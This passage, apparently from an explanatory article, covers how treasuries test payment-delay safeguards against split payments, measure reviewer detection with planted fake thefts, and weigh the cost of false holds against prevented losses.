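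Some changes to personal safeguards also need a delay. Under India's April proposal, customers could have joined the trusted-person scheme at any time but would have had to wait 24 hours to leave it or name a different person. Without that wait, a scammer could have told the victim to name an accomplice, who could then have approved the transfer immediately.

### Testing whether the delays work

A treasury can test its defences against payment splitting by splitting a payment itself, either on a copy of the wallet or by paying another account it owns. The table shows three such tests on the repaired CodeHawks treasury, which adds up payments over rolling windows.

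| Drill | Correct result | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Request 112 payments of 0.9 ETH together | The last payment waits seven days | The system judges payments separately |
| Request 9.9 ETH and 90.1 ETH together | The larger payment waits seven days | The window for the top tier is too short |
| Send 0.9 ETH just before midnight and request another 0.9 ETH just after | The second payment waits about a day | The total resets at a fixed time |

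The staff should repeat these drills whenever they change a threshold, and should try them from several wallets as well.

Reviewers need testing too, which can be done by planting fake thefts in the queue, directed to an account the treasury controls, and recording how long reviewers take to cancel them. The delay formula uses a detection rate that is largely a guess without this test. The test needs a fair number of fakes, because reviewers who catch 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of such thefts. The fakes also have to be as well disguised as real thefts, or the test will overestimate the detection rate.

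Counting payments just below each threshold can reveal evasion that the drills don't cover. If the treasury used to make about as many payments of 9 to 10 ETH as of 10 to 11 ETH, but now makes 30 of the smaller ones and four of the larger, people are probably trimming or splitting payments to stay under 10 ETH. Several payments to one recipient within a few days would suggest splitting. If the senders are honest, the next tier's delay may be too long or its threshold too low. An even spread doesn't rule out splitting, because someone who divides 100 ETH into pieces of 0.2 ETH stays far below every threshold.

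The share of false holds doesn't show by itself whether delays are worthwhile, because nearly all held payments are legitimate when fraud is rare. Suppose a treasury holds 1,000 payments in a year for an average of 20 hours each. People cancel 12 of them, and a later check finds that nine were mistakes or thefts and three were legitimate. If delaying a legitimate payment costs $5 an hour, the 991 false holds cost about $99,000. The delays therefore saved money if the nine bad payments would have lost more than about $11,000 each on average. The treasury should calculate this separately for each tier, since the delays can save money overall even when those in a lower tier lose money.

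A year without cancellations could mean that nothing bad happened or that nobody was checking, and the planted thefts can show which. If reviewers catch the planted thefts and real losses are low, the treasury can consider shorter delays. If reviewers miss them, the treasury has to fix the review process before it changes the delays. In an approval system, a similar warning sign is that reviewers approve almost everything, especially if they spend only a few seconds on each decision.

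The timing of cancellations shows whether a delay is the right length. If reviewers cancel 40 bad payments on the first day, eight on the second and two on the third, each day catches roughly 80% of those still waiting, and the treasury can estimate how many a fourth day would catch. It also has to count bad payments discovered only after they went out, or the delay will look more effective than it is. If most cancellations come in the final hour, reviewers are probably waiting until the deadline to check payments, and a longer delay would only make them check later.
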